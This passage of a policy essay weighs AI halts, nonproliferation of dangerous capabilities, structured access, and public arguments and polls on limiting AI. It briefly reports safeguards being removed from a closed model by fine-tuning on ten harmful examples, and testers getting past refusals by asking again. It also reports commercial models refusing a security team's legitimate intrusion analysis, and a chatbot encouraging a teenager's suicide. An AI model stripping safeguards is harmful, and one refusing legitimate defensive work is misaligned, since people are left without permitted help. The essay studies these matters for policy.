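The chance of tyranny might be that high because enforcing a halt requires more intrusive monitoring than nuclear controls do, a difference that comparisons between the two tend to hide. Inspectors can track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity, but AI chips are general-purpose, so checking what they compute means looking into their users' work. The authority in charge would control a resource that every economy wanted, and it would have a standing reason to search for secret projects. If a leader who wanted to keep power permanently took control of that authority,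 much of the means to do so would already be in place. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, names the concentration of power among his main worries about international versions of it. Some of this risk arises before any halt, because the chip tracking that Barnett recommends as a precaution is also the beginning of the control system.

The treaty proposal accepts that someone could abuse the treaty, and calls for narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Its main reply is that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. *q* in the formula should then be the tyranny that controls add minus the tyranny they prevent, and could be negative. This reply is fair, but it depends on the halt lasting until better institutions exist. A regime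 that concentrated power for ten years and then collapsed would add to both dangers.

The same calculation gives different results for the three positions. Assuming the same invented yearly loss of benefits, Anthropic's six-week delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, and it creates no new authority that anyone could abuse. The lost benefits from a twenty-year halt would alone cancel the whole two-point gain. If *q* is also 1.9%, the halt would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 3.5 points to break even. That would not trouble Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is near certain and that a long halt would remove most of it. People who put the danger at 10% have to care much more about how the controls work and who runs them. Carlsmith accepts that these trade-offs could weigh against every available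 form of restraint, even while a significant risk from AI remains.

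## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

Someone can reject every proposal for a halt and still want to limit who holds the most capable AI. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means letting a dangerous capability exist while limiting how many actors can obtain it, through control of chips, model weights or access. The danger comes from people who would use AI to kill or sabotage, so the argument applies even if AI systems always obey their users. It holds only if wider access would add substantially to what those people can already do, and if restrictions would keep the capability from them for long enough to matter.

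### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

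His main example starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the excluded students would work out the reason. Even if it confiscated glass and batteries and watched everyone constantly, people would still destroy many cities.

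Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

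The argument for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands is that the risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have them, even if human nature stays the same. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they had the means. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that any of them would do it is about one in ten thousand, but if a billion people do, about a hundred of them would.

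The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device, and thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. The case for nonproliferation is therefore easiest to make in biology. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines.

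Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is heading towards easy nukes and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis also covers dangers that nonproliferation can't address. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, a weapon gives a great power a strong reason to strike first. Keeping that weapon in few hands doesn't help, because the danger comes from those who already hold it.

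### Chips, weights and customers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turned this reasoning into a policy for AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want exactly the capabilities that would trigger it. They expect superpowers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that seeks dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Deterrence works poorly on terrorists and small pariah states, so they propose keeping the technology away from them altogether. Under this plan, China would be among the few with access to it.

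Some proponents of restriction would share or restrict a technology depending on whether it favours attack or defence. They think society should widely share technologies that mainly help defenders, and restrict those that mainly help attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put engineered pathogens in the second group because a virus can spread much faster than anyone can develop a cure. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure in that group because of "patch lag". Operators of power grids and water plants may leave known flaws open for years, since the systems have to run without interruption or the software supplier has gone out of business.

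The plan has three parts:

- *Chips.* The aim is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the records put them. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays, accurately enough to identify the country, and switch itself off if someone moved it abroad.
- *Weights.* Developers would protect model weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to protect them against a superpower, partly because a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals and excluding them would cripple the companies. Governments would agree never to allow the open release of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
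- *Access.* Developers would filter dangerous requests and verify their customers, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could use capabilities that an anonymous account could not.

This restriction is narrower than a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government tests of safeguards, but they advise against licensing developers, because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly liable when someone uses its model to cause serious harm. A laboratory could still train whatever it liked, but chips and the sharing of the most dangerous results would be restricted by default.

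### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Each nuclear bomb needs its own supply of uranium, but anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy the file. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, and notes that the attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. The first release therefore matters most. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons may be worse than losing them to a rival superpower, which would at least have its own reasons to keep them from terrorists.

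Restricting AI would also affect more people with legitimate uses than restricting enriched uranium does. Hardly anyone needs enriched uranium for daily life, so governments can withhold it from nearly everyone with little harm. People use capable AI mostly for harmless purposes, and in cybersecurity the harmless and harmful uses can begin with the same request. For example, a program that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is useful both to someone who wants to break in and to whoever has to fix it.

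The comparison with fissile material works best for chips, which are physical and come from very few manufacturers. But the cost of running a model at a given level of ability can fall quickly, while the amount of fissile material a bomb needs does not. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models, but it becomes steadily less effective at stopping people from running models that others have already trained and published.

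### Structured access

The main alternative to publishing weights is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, places structured access at one end of a range of release methods, with downloadable weights in between and fully open systems at the other end. Because every request goes through the developer, it can watch for suspicious patterns, ban an account, repair a weak safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. It can also sort customers into tiers, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

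These controls can be bypassed. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for under $0.20 by using OpenAI's customisation service to train it on ten harmful examples. He concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the basic weakness. That seems too strong, because OpenAI could change or close its service once it knew about the attack, whereas a developer cannot fix copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

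The more awkward problem is that safeguards also block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the team finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The team ran the model itself, which also kept the sensitive evidence in-house. A provider could have approved Hugging Face in advance as a trusted customer, and Commey suggests emergency access of this kind, but it would only help people who applied before they needed it.

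### What a model adds

Dangerous information existed before AI did, so a model that repeats what is in a textbook may add little. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, whose work Commey builds on, argued that the risk of an open model should be judged against its substitutes. The marginal risk of a model is the extra harm people can do with it, beyond what they could do with the tools already available:

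marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If each new model raises the risk by a tenth over the last, every release looks minor, yet ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. A developer who compares its model only with last month's rival will never find a large marginal risk, while a critic who compares it with a world before AI nearly always will. Last month's rival is the right baseline for deciding on one release if that rival is already freely available, since withholding the new model can't remove it. But the world before AI is a better baseline for deciding whether to allow open releases at all.

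The most direct evidence in biology is a randomised trial published in February 2026. It assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The main endpoint was completing all the tasks needed to model the production of a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

Critics of restriction can fairly cite this trial. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But the trial suggests that advice of this quality did not turn novices into competent experimenters. Most of them failed with or without it, so the main obstacle was probably a lack of something other than information, such as practical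 skill.

But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation puts the difference between the groups anywhere from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group, so the models might nearly have doubled the success rate. The trial also did not test people who already have laboratory training, who might lack only advice, or the stronger models released since. Participants did not have to obtain restricted materials or spread anything. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots let just anyone make a virus, but it is weak evidence about what a trained group could do with a model from late 2026.

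The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from tests of models working alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. The tasks ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to problems that usually need ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each.

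The other was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. Completing it takes 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. An attempt cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which completed fewer steps. Safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of the short tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again.

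The simulated network had no security staff trying to remove the intruder, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there shows that a model can string together many steps of an attack on a weak network, but not that it could break into a well-defended bank. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

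The bigger gap for nonproliferation is that AISI's tests had no human control group. They measure what a model can do, but marginal risk depends on how much the model helps a particular attacker. A state hacking unit might only work somewhat faster with GLM-5.2, while someone who has never hacked anything could gain a great deal. The tests were not designed to find out how many such people would try.

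### How long withholding lasts

If the strongest closed models are the most dangerous, a laboratory that keeps its weights private delays wider access to dangerous capabilities only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In tests that July, AISI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

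Both estimates describe how quickly others caught up with past models. AISI warns that its figure may not apply to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. Open-weight developers might take longer to match them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 offers an early sign. According to Aspen Digital, British and American government testers who examined it that summer found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest frontier models.

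Any particular person's wait can also be shorter or longer than the lag. A hostile intelligence service might steal the weights on the first day. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it, but recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so a small hospital could download the model but be unable to use it. Commey therefore asks who the delay affects.

### A model of who gets delayed

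Commey considers a laboratory that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence, and three groups that want it. If the laboratory refuses them access, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can try to steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign model, or train a copy on the original's answers. Distributed defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for a substitute but have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

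The model gives adversaries and defenders each a yearly rate of finding an adequate substitute, λS and λD, so that their average waits are 1/λS and 1/λD years. It discounts the future at a rate ρ. The expected discounted time that a group spends with the capability, if the laboratory withholds it, is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

The time a group has with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more time than defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate, λS, is greater than the defenders' rate, λD. If defenders find substitutes faster, they have more time.

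Commey's illustrative starting values assume that, under withholding, adversaries obtain the capability at a rate of 0.95 per year (λS) and defenders at 0.70 (λD), so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. With a discount rate (ρ) of 0.35, immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years with the capability. Withholding reduces this to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more (0.95 years) than adversaries do (0.77).

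In another of Commey's examples, the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. Most defenders would then have a substitute within a year whatever the laboratory did, while most adversaries would not. If both groups found the model equally useful, release would add about 3.7 times as much expected capability to adversaries as to defenders at the one-year mark. Advocates of withholding usually have this situation in mind.

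As Commey notes, neither comparison is enough to decide whether withholding is a good idea. Withholding delays adversaries somewhat even when they find substitutes faster. It also keeps the AI model from opportunists, who have almost no substitutes and would gain nearly the full benefit from release. Release is also irreversible. But it brings privacy, competition and other ordinary benefits, and many independent defenders may find flaws that a few selected ones would miss. In a simplified version of Commey's model, controlled access is best when λS is below some threshold and release is best above it, but with enough misuse or enough benefit on one side, there is no threshold.

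The full model compares four policies. Commey calculated their value at the starting assumptions and then at 2,048 other combinations of inputs.

| Policy | Value at the starting assumptions (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe misuse, slow adversaries |
| Defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, but large gains from broad defence |
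| Open weights with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, fast adversaries |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

The percentages are shares of combinations of invented inputs, not the chance that each policy is right. They depend on the ranges chosen for those inputs: controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. It wins 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The model is mainly useful for showing which facts people would have to disagree about. Nobody has measured λS or λD, and the published lag of open-weight models is a different quantity from both.

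Even so, the framework helps to separate biology from hacking, which public debate often conflates. Giving everyone access to AI with an expert's knowledge of virology would mostly empower opportunists. No large group of volunteers could fix weaknesses in the human immune system in response, and a pandemic cannot be undone. These factors all favour control. In cybersecurity, sophisticated attackers already have good tools, and thousands of outside programmers can repair software if they have the means to find the flaws. The case for withholding a hacking model is therefore much less certain, and depends heavily on how many new attackers its release would create.

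In both fields, a laboratory acting alone can keep a capability from opportunists only until someone else publishes a comparable model. If an open-weight one appears within four to seven months, opportunists just have to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues' red line on virologist models would therefore have to bind Chinese developers, who made both of the open-weight models in AISI's July tests. Hendrycks and colleagues hope self-interest will be enough to secure China's agreement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its weapons material because neither country gained from letting terrorists have it. But China officially promotes open-source AI abroad, particularly in poorer countries, so Beijing is more likely to accept a ban limited to a few biological capabilities than a general rule against open weights.

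### Pushing the risk somewhere else

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restriction can backfire even if it delays some dangerous people. Most countries can't train a frontier model. Researchers he cites found in 2024 that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips for advanced AI. Open weights let the others adapt a finished model on hardware they already have. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to unsanctioned tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less of users' activity.

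Gomes has sound evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and in a 2025 survey 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But an employee who pastes a report into an unapproved chatbot is very different from a terrorist looking for a pathogen. Evidence that people evade bans on convenient products doesn't establish that a rule against publishing one kind of biological model would leave more people able to make a weapon. That would happen only if the restriction pushed dangerous users towards something better than they would otherwise have had, and he offers no example.

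His argument is more persuasive on fairness. A rule written in Washington or Brussels could leave a poorer country's health ministry dependent on a foreign company that can read its data and cut off its service, without making that country's citizens any safer.

Gomes would instead let weights circulate and put the controls in the hardware. New chips would keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and check in periodically with an oversight body. Several parties would have to approve any order to restrict a chip, so no single government could shut down its rivals' chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly proposes self-locking chips. Both plans would put powerful hardware under an authority's control, and they differ mainly on whether the weights should circulate freely.

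The hardware plan would work poorly against the users Gomes worries about most. He stresses that small models now run on consumer machines and that anyone can strip their safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. His proposed record-keeping would start only at a set level of computing power, far above what that job needs, and older chips would stay in use for years without controls. He concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and that governments could use chip controls for surveillance or repression. His position is therefore compatible with a ban on publishing virologist models, provided that the affected countries get some other form of access.

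### A head start for defenders

The best reply to the objection about the short lag is that a few months may be enough. If a laboratory gives its new model to the people who maintain important software, they can find and repair flaws before attackers get anything as good. AISI therefore describes the lag as "preparation time". A laboratory that stays ahead can also renew the head start, because it will have a stronger model to share by the time the previous one has an open equivalent.

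Commey's model has a formula for this. Selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a yearly rate μ, and the model reaches the public after τ years. The probability that the defenders finish before both the public release and the adversaries' discovery of a substitute is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

Commey uses it for a release date that the laboratory chooses, but it applies equally if a rival's open-weight model ends the window. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, so deployment takes just under five months on average. With the adversaries' rate still at 0.95, defenders have about a 50% chance of finishing in time with a four-month window and about 63% with a seven-month window. The narrowing lag that AISI measured therefore lowers the defenders' chances, but even the shorter window is worth having.

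Slow defenders do much worse. If deployment takes two years on average, four months of secrecy gives them about a 13% chance of finishing in time, and seven months about 20%. Even unlimited secrecy would raise the figure only to 34%, because adversaries would usually find a substitute first. Browser makers can fix a flaw and update most users within weeks, but the water plants and power grids in Hendrycks and colleagues' scenarios are among the slowest systems to patch. A head start therefore helps least with the targets that worry them most. In biology, a few months would hardly be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone give it to everyone.

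Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent answer to misuse. They want to use the time it provides to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, work that falls more to governments and operators than to laboratories. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that reports flaws found with AI to the organisations that can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly organisations had fixed them. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a head start or never protected anyone.

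## The democratic, economic and moral case for limits

People can want AI restricted without believing that it will kill anyone. They may object that nobody consulted them, that AI threatens their livelihood, that a new data centre has raised their electricity bill, or that their children confide in a chatbot. These complaints are mostly about AI that works as its makers intend, so a developer could prove its model safe from rebellion and misuse without addressing any of them.

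### Who agreed to this?

Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* argued in 2023 that a few chief executives had decided, without everyone else's consent, that machines smarter than people should exist. Public debate then skipped straight to how to control them. In the press release for his bill to ban superintelligence, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Bernie Sanders similarly objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules.

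A conservative essay in the magazine Compact focuses more on speed. It argues that people can take responsibility for their lives only if they have some idea of what is coming, and that a democracy must be able to refuse what a powerful faction calls progress.

But nobody voted on the telephone or the internet either, and people's use of AI looks like a kind of consent. By December 2025, nearly half of registered voters were using it at least monthly, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Still, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the automation of their job, and people who never use AI can't opt out of its effects on the labour market. The consent argument is therefore stronger against changes nobody can escape than against a product people choose. If the public chose to press ahead, restrictionists who rely on this argument would have to accept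 the result.

### Work and bargaining power

The Compact writer also argues that losing jobs to AI would weaken citizens politically. Governments grant rights partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Some oil-rich states can neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil, a problem known as the resource curse. If AI did most of the work and robots did the fighting, any government could neglect its citizens in the same way. People would still lack leverage over their government even if a basic income replaced their wages.

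One popular remedy is partial nationalisation of the AI companies, and according to the same essay, Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon have both endorsed plans for it. Public ownership might spread the money more fairly, but it would also give the state a large income that doesn't depend on taxing workers, which is the danger in the resource-curse argument.

Economists are worried too. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI could displace workers on a large scale. It proposed no particular policy. Acemoglu signed because it called for steering AI towards complementing human workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith did not sign, partly because he thinks steering is close to impossible, as he explained in Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign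 the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*. James Watt, for example, could not have known in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. If Smith is right, governments shouldn't try to pick job-friendly inventions, but they might still want slower change so that workers have time to adjust.

The evidence of harm so far is thin. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reported that no study had yet found a significant effect on the overall labour market. Federal Reserve researchers estimated that the United States had about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected three years after ChatGPT's launch, but another study put the start of the slump months before the launch. Restrictionists can answer that if workers wait for proof, they may lose the power to demand anything before it arrives. This argument, like the one for keeping a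 halt possible, would justify acting early in any year.

### Data centres and their neighbours

The largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts of electricity. Some now draw up to 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, according to Kirsten Stade in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). Her article introduces the "Limits to AI Act", which is meant to limit AI's threats to people and the natural world. CASSE, a group that campaigns for an end to economic growth, published the proposal in November 2026. Stade mentions the fear of losing control of AI, but then turns to harms she considers already real: data centres' energy and water use, air pollution and noise.

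The 2025 paper *Limits to AI Growth* argues that companies respond to each physical limit in ways that let them keep scaling for a while, and that other people bear the social and environmental damage. On this view, even a perfectly safe AI industry would need a limit on its growth, whereas a moratorium tied to safety rules would end once the rules were in place.

The electricity argument is sounder than the one about water. A City Journal reviewer who is hostile to limits points out that the journalist Karen Hao had to correct a figure for a Chilean data centre's water use because her source documents were wrong by a factor of 1,000. The reviewer accepts that electricity is a more serious problem. Financial Express' *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill* (2026) cites an estimate that data centres' share of American power use could rise from about 4.5% to between 9% and 17% by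 2030.

But objections about costs can be met by covering those costs. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider making data centres that draw over 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of supplying them. One of its sponsors, the Republican Gabe Evans, wants America to build the infrastructure and beat China. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), voters in November's elections passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, out of roughly 45 measures on the subject. Their main concerns were bills, noise and strained infrastructure. These are good reasons for compensation or a local veto, but much weaker reasons for a national limit on AI capabilities.

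### Machines that talk like people

The conservative essay in American Affairs argues that extinction and mass unemployment are too speculative to organise politics around, and lists four nearer dangers. Students hand in work they didn't write. Users believe well-phrased claims that chatbots have made up. Lonely people turn to chatbots for friendship and therapy. The fourth danger is moral, because ordering around something that seems human may make people callous, and nobody is clearly responsible when a chatbot does harm.

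The writer argues that most of these risks come from the interface rather than from the model's abilities. People trust an attentive, flattering voice more than an encyclopaedia. The writer proposes keeping such products away from children until the products meet design standards that prevent them from exploiting young minds. This rule is restrictionist but narrow, because it wouldn't limit what a laboratory could train.

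Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress in September 2025 about their 16-year-old son, who took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him. Such cases justify concern about how companies design chatbots for children, but they don't show how common the harm is or whether chatbots help more troubled teenagers than they hurt.

Compact's writer would also limit what adults can use. The writer wants to restrict the spread of AI that imitates human personality and competes with writers and artists, and to end the pursuit of superintelligence, because humans are no longer the only bearers of language. Like Grace, the writer cites human cloning as a precedent. Because this argument doesn't depend on measurable injury to anyone, it is hard to refute and hard to turn into a rule that people who don't share it would accept.

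The worry extends beyond conservatives. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, an academic describes a chatbot that offered insights before he had reached them. He fears that people who delegate intellectual work lose the understanding that comes from doing it. He argues that people need deliberate limits because AI's immediate benefits are so tempting.

### The same measure for different reasons

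Sanders's data-centre bill draws on most of these arguments. It would freeze construction until Congress passed laws that would require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's gains with workers, guarantee union jobs, protect electricity customers and the environment, rule out subsidies, and give each community a veto over new sites. Heffernan (2026), who lists these conditions in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, calls the bill an attempt to strangle the industry.

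The main argument for the superintelligence bill, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, is the danger of losing control of AI. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued its rules. Individuals who violated either the ban or the pause could face 20 years in prison. The threshold is ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, so the pause would not cover a model of DeepSeek-R1's size.

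The definition of superintelligence may be too broad. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release is narrower and includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A court applying the broader wording might decide that a model already on sale was banned.

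On the populist right, Bannon helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. Woolf reports that a compromise collapsed after he and others angrily contacted Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republicans who opposed it had different reasons. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that it violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wanted to save a child-protection law but also wanted Texas to regulate lightly. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind.

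Left and right also agree on the local veto. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, proposed a bill that would give communities the same power as Sanders's bill. Sanders says he wants AI to benefit more people than just the wealthiest, while a candidate to succeed DeSantis campaigned against data centres that push up energy bills. On superintelligence, the reasons are almost opposed. Sanders denounces "AI oligarchs", but Compact's writer wants to save capitalism from a technology that could end the market in human labour, and calls claims of unacceptable environmental damage overblown.

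These differences matter more for deciding who runs a restriction and when it ends than for starting one. Clean power, cheap electricity and union contracts would satisfy several of Sanders's conditions but would not answer the conservative objection. Sanders would also create a cabinet department to approve advanced models, whereas Compact's writer distrusts regulators enough to prefer rejecting the technology outright.

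### What the polls show

Several polls have found that majorities favor caution on AI. The table includes results from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the polls reported by Fox News and Vox.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
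|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Axios Harris | May 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
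| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | American adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% |

The wording of the questions probably inflates some of these majorities. Axios Harris asked people to choose between making errors and getting something right, and few people will choose errors. AP-NORC asked about speed without giving a reason for any answer, and found a smaller majority for caution.

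Most respondents to the CBS poll worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many people seem to want both safety and a lead over China, and these goals conflict unless China also slows down or the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

Support for "regulation" is even harder to interpret, because the word covers so many different policies. Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, describes proposals in Congress that range from reporting security incidents to the Sanders ban, with standards for AI agents and emergency shutdown powers in between. Someone who wants AI regulated might support only the mildest of these. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, more than chose Congress or the states.

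The 2023 poll is the best evidence of public support for a ban, and the CBS result doesn't contradict it, since people can oppose superintelligence and still want better chatbots. But the 2023 poll is three years old, and respondents did not have to weigh prison sentences or a pause on current models. The House version of the ban had only 12 co-sponsors by November 2026, all Democrats. Co-sponsorship understates how many members would vote for a bill, but 12 is still far below the 417 votes for protecting electricity customers.

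### Would the alliance win the right limits?

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (December 2022), Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of MIRI) warned that such an alliance could lock in badly aimed rules. He argued that the main inputs to AI are compute, data and better algorithms, and that restricting one leaves the others free to advance and changes what kind of AI developers build. For instance, if copyright law allowed training only on public-domain works, models would learn mostly from people who wrote more than 95 years ago, which might make it harder to teach them present-day values. Suddenly ending a restriction could also release a burst of rapid progress, known as an overhang.

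Commenters replied that most artists wanted consent and payment rather than a ban on using their work. One added that any rule will hinder some safety research, so rules should be judged by whether they hinder dangerous research more than safety research.

Sanders's data-centre freeze does fairly well on that test at first, because it restricts compute, the input that catastrophic-risk campaigners most want to control. The conditions for ending it are less well aimed, since Congress could settle every safety question and still have to keep the freeze because of a dispute about union jobs. Meanwhile, developers could improve their algorithms on existing machines or build abroad in countries with comparable laws. The superintelligence bill is much better targeted, and a ban on companion chatbots for children would hardly affect catastrophic risk.

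Barnett made an exception, which has since become more important, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. He thought that helping loosely allied groups pass badly designed rules would then be desperate but sensible. He also correctly expected later chances to pass rules explicitly meant to prevent extinction. The Sanders–Casar bill is one such chance, but it is unlikely to pass on the extinction argument alone.

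Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would need a broad alliance partly because Democrats alone could not override a veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so supporters should expect a veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives, many of whom would have to support it for reasons Sanders doesn't share.

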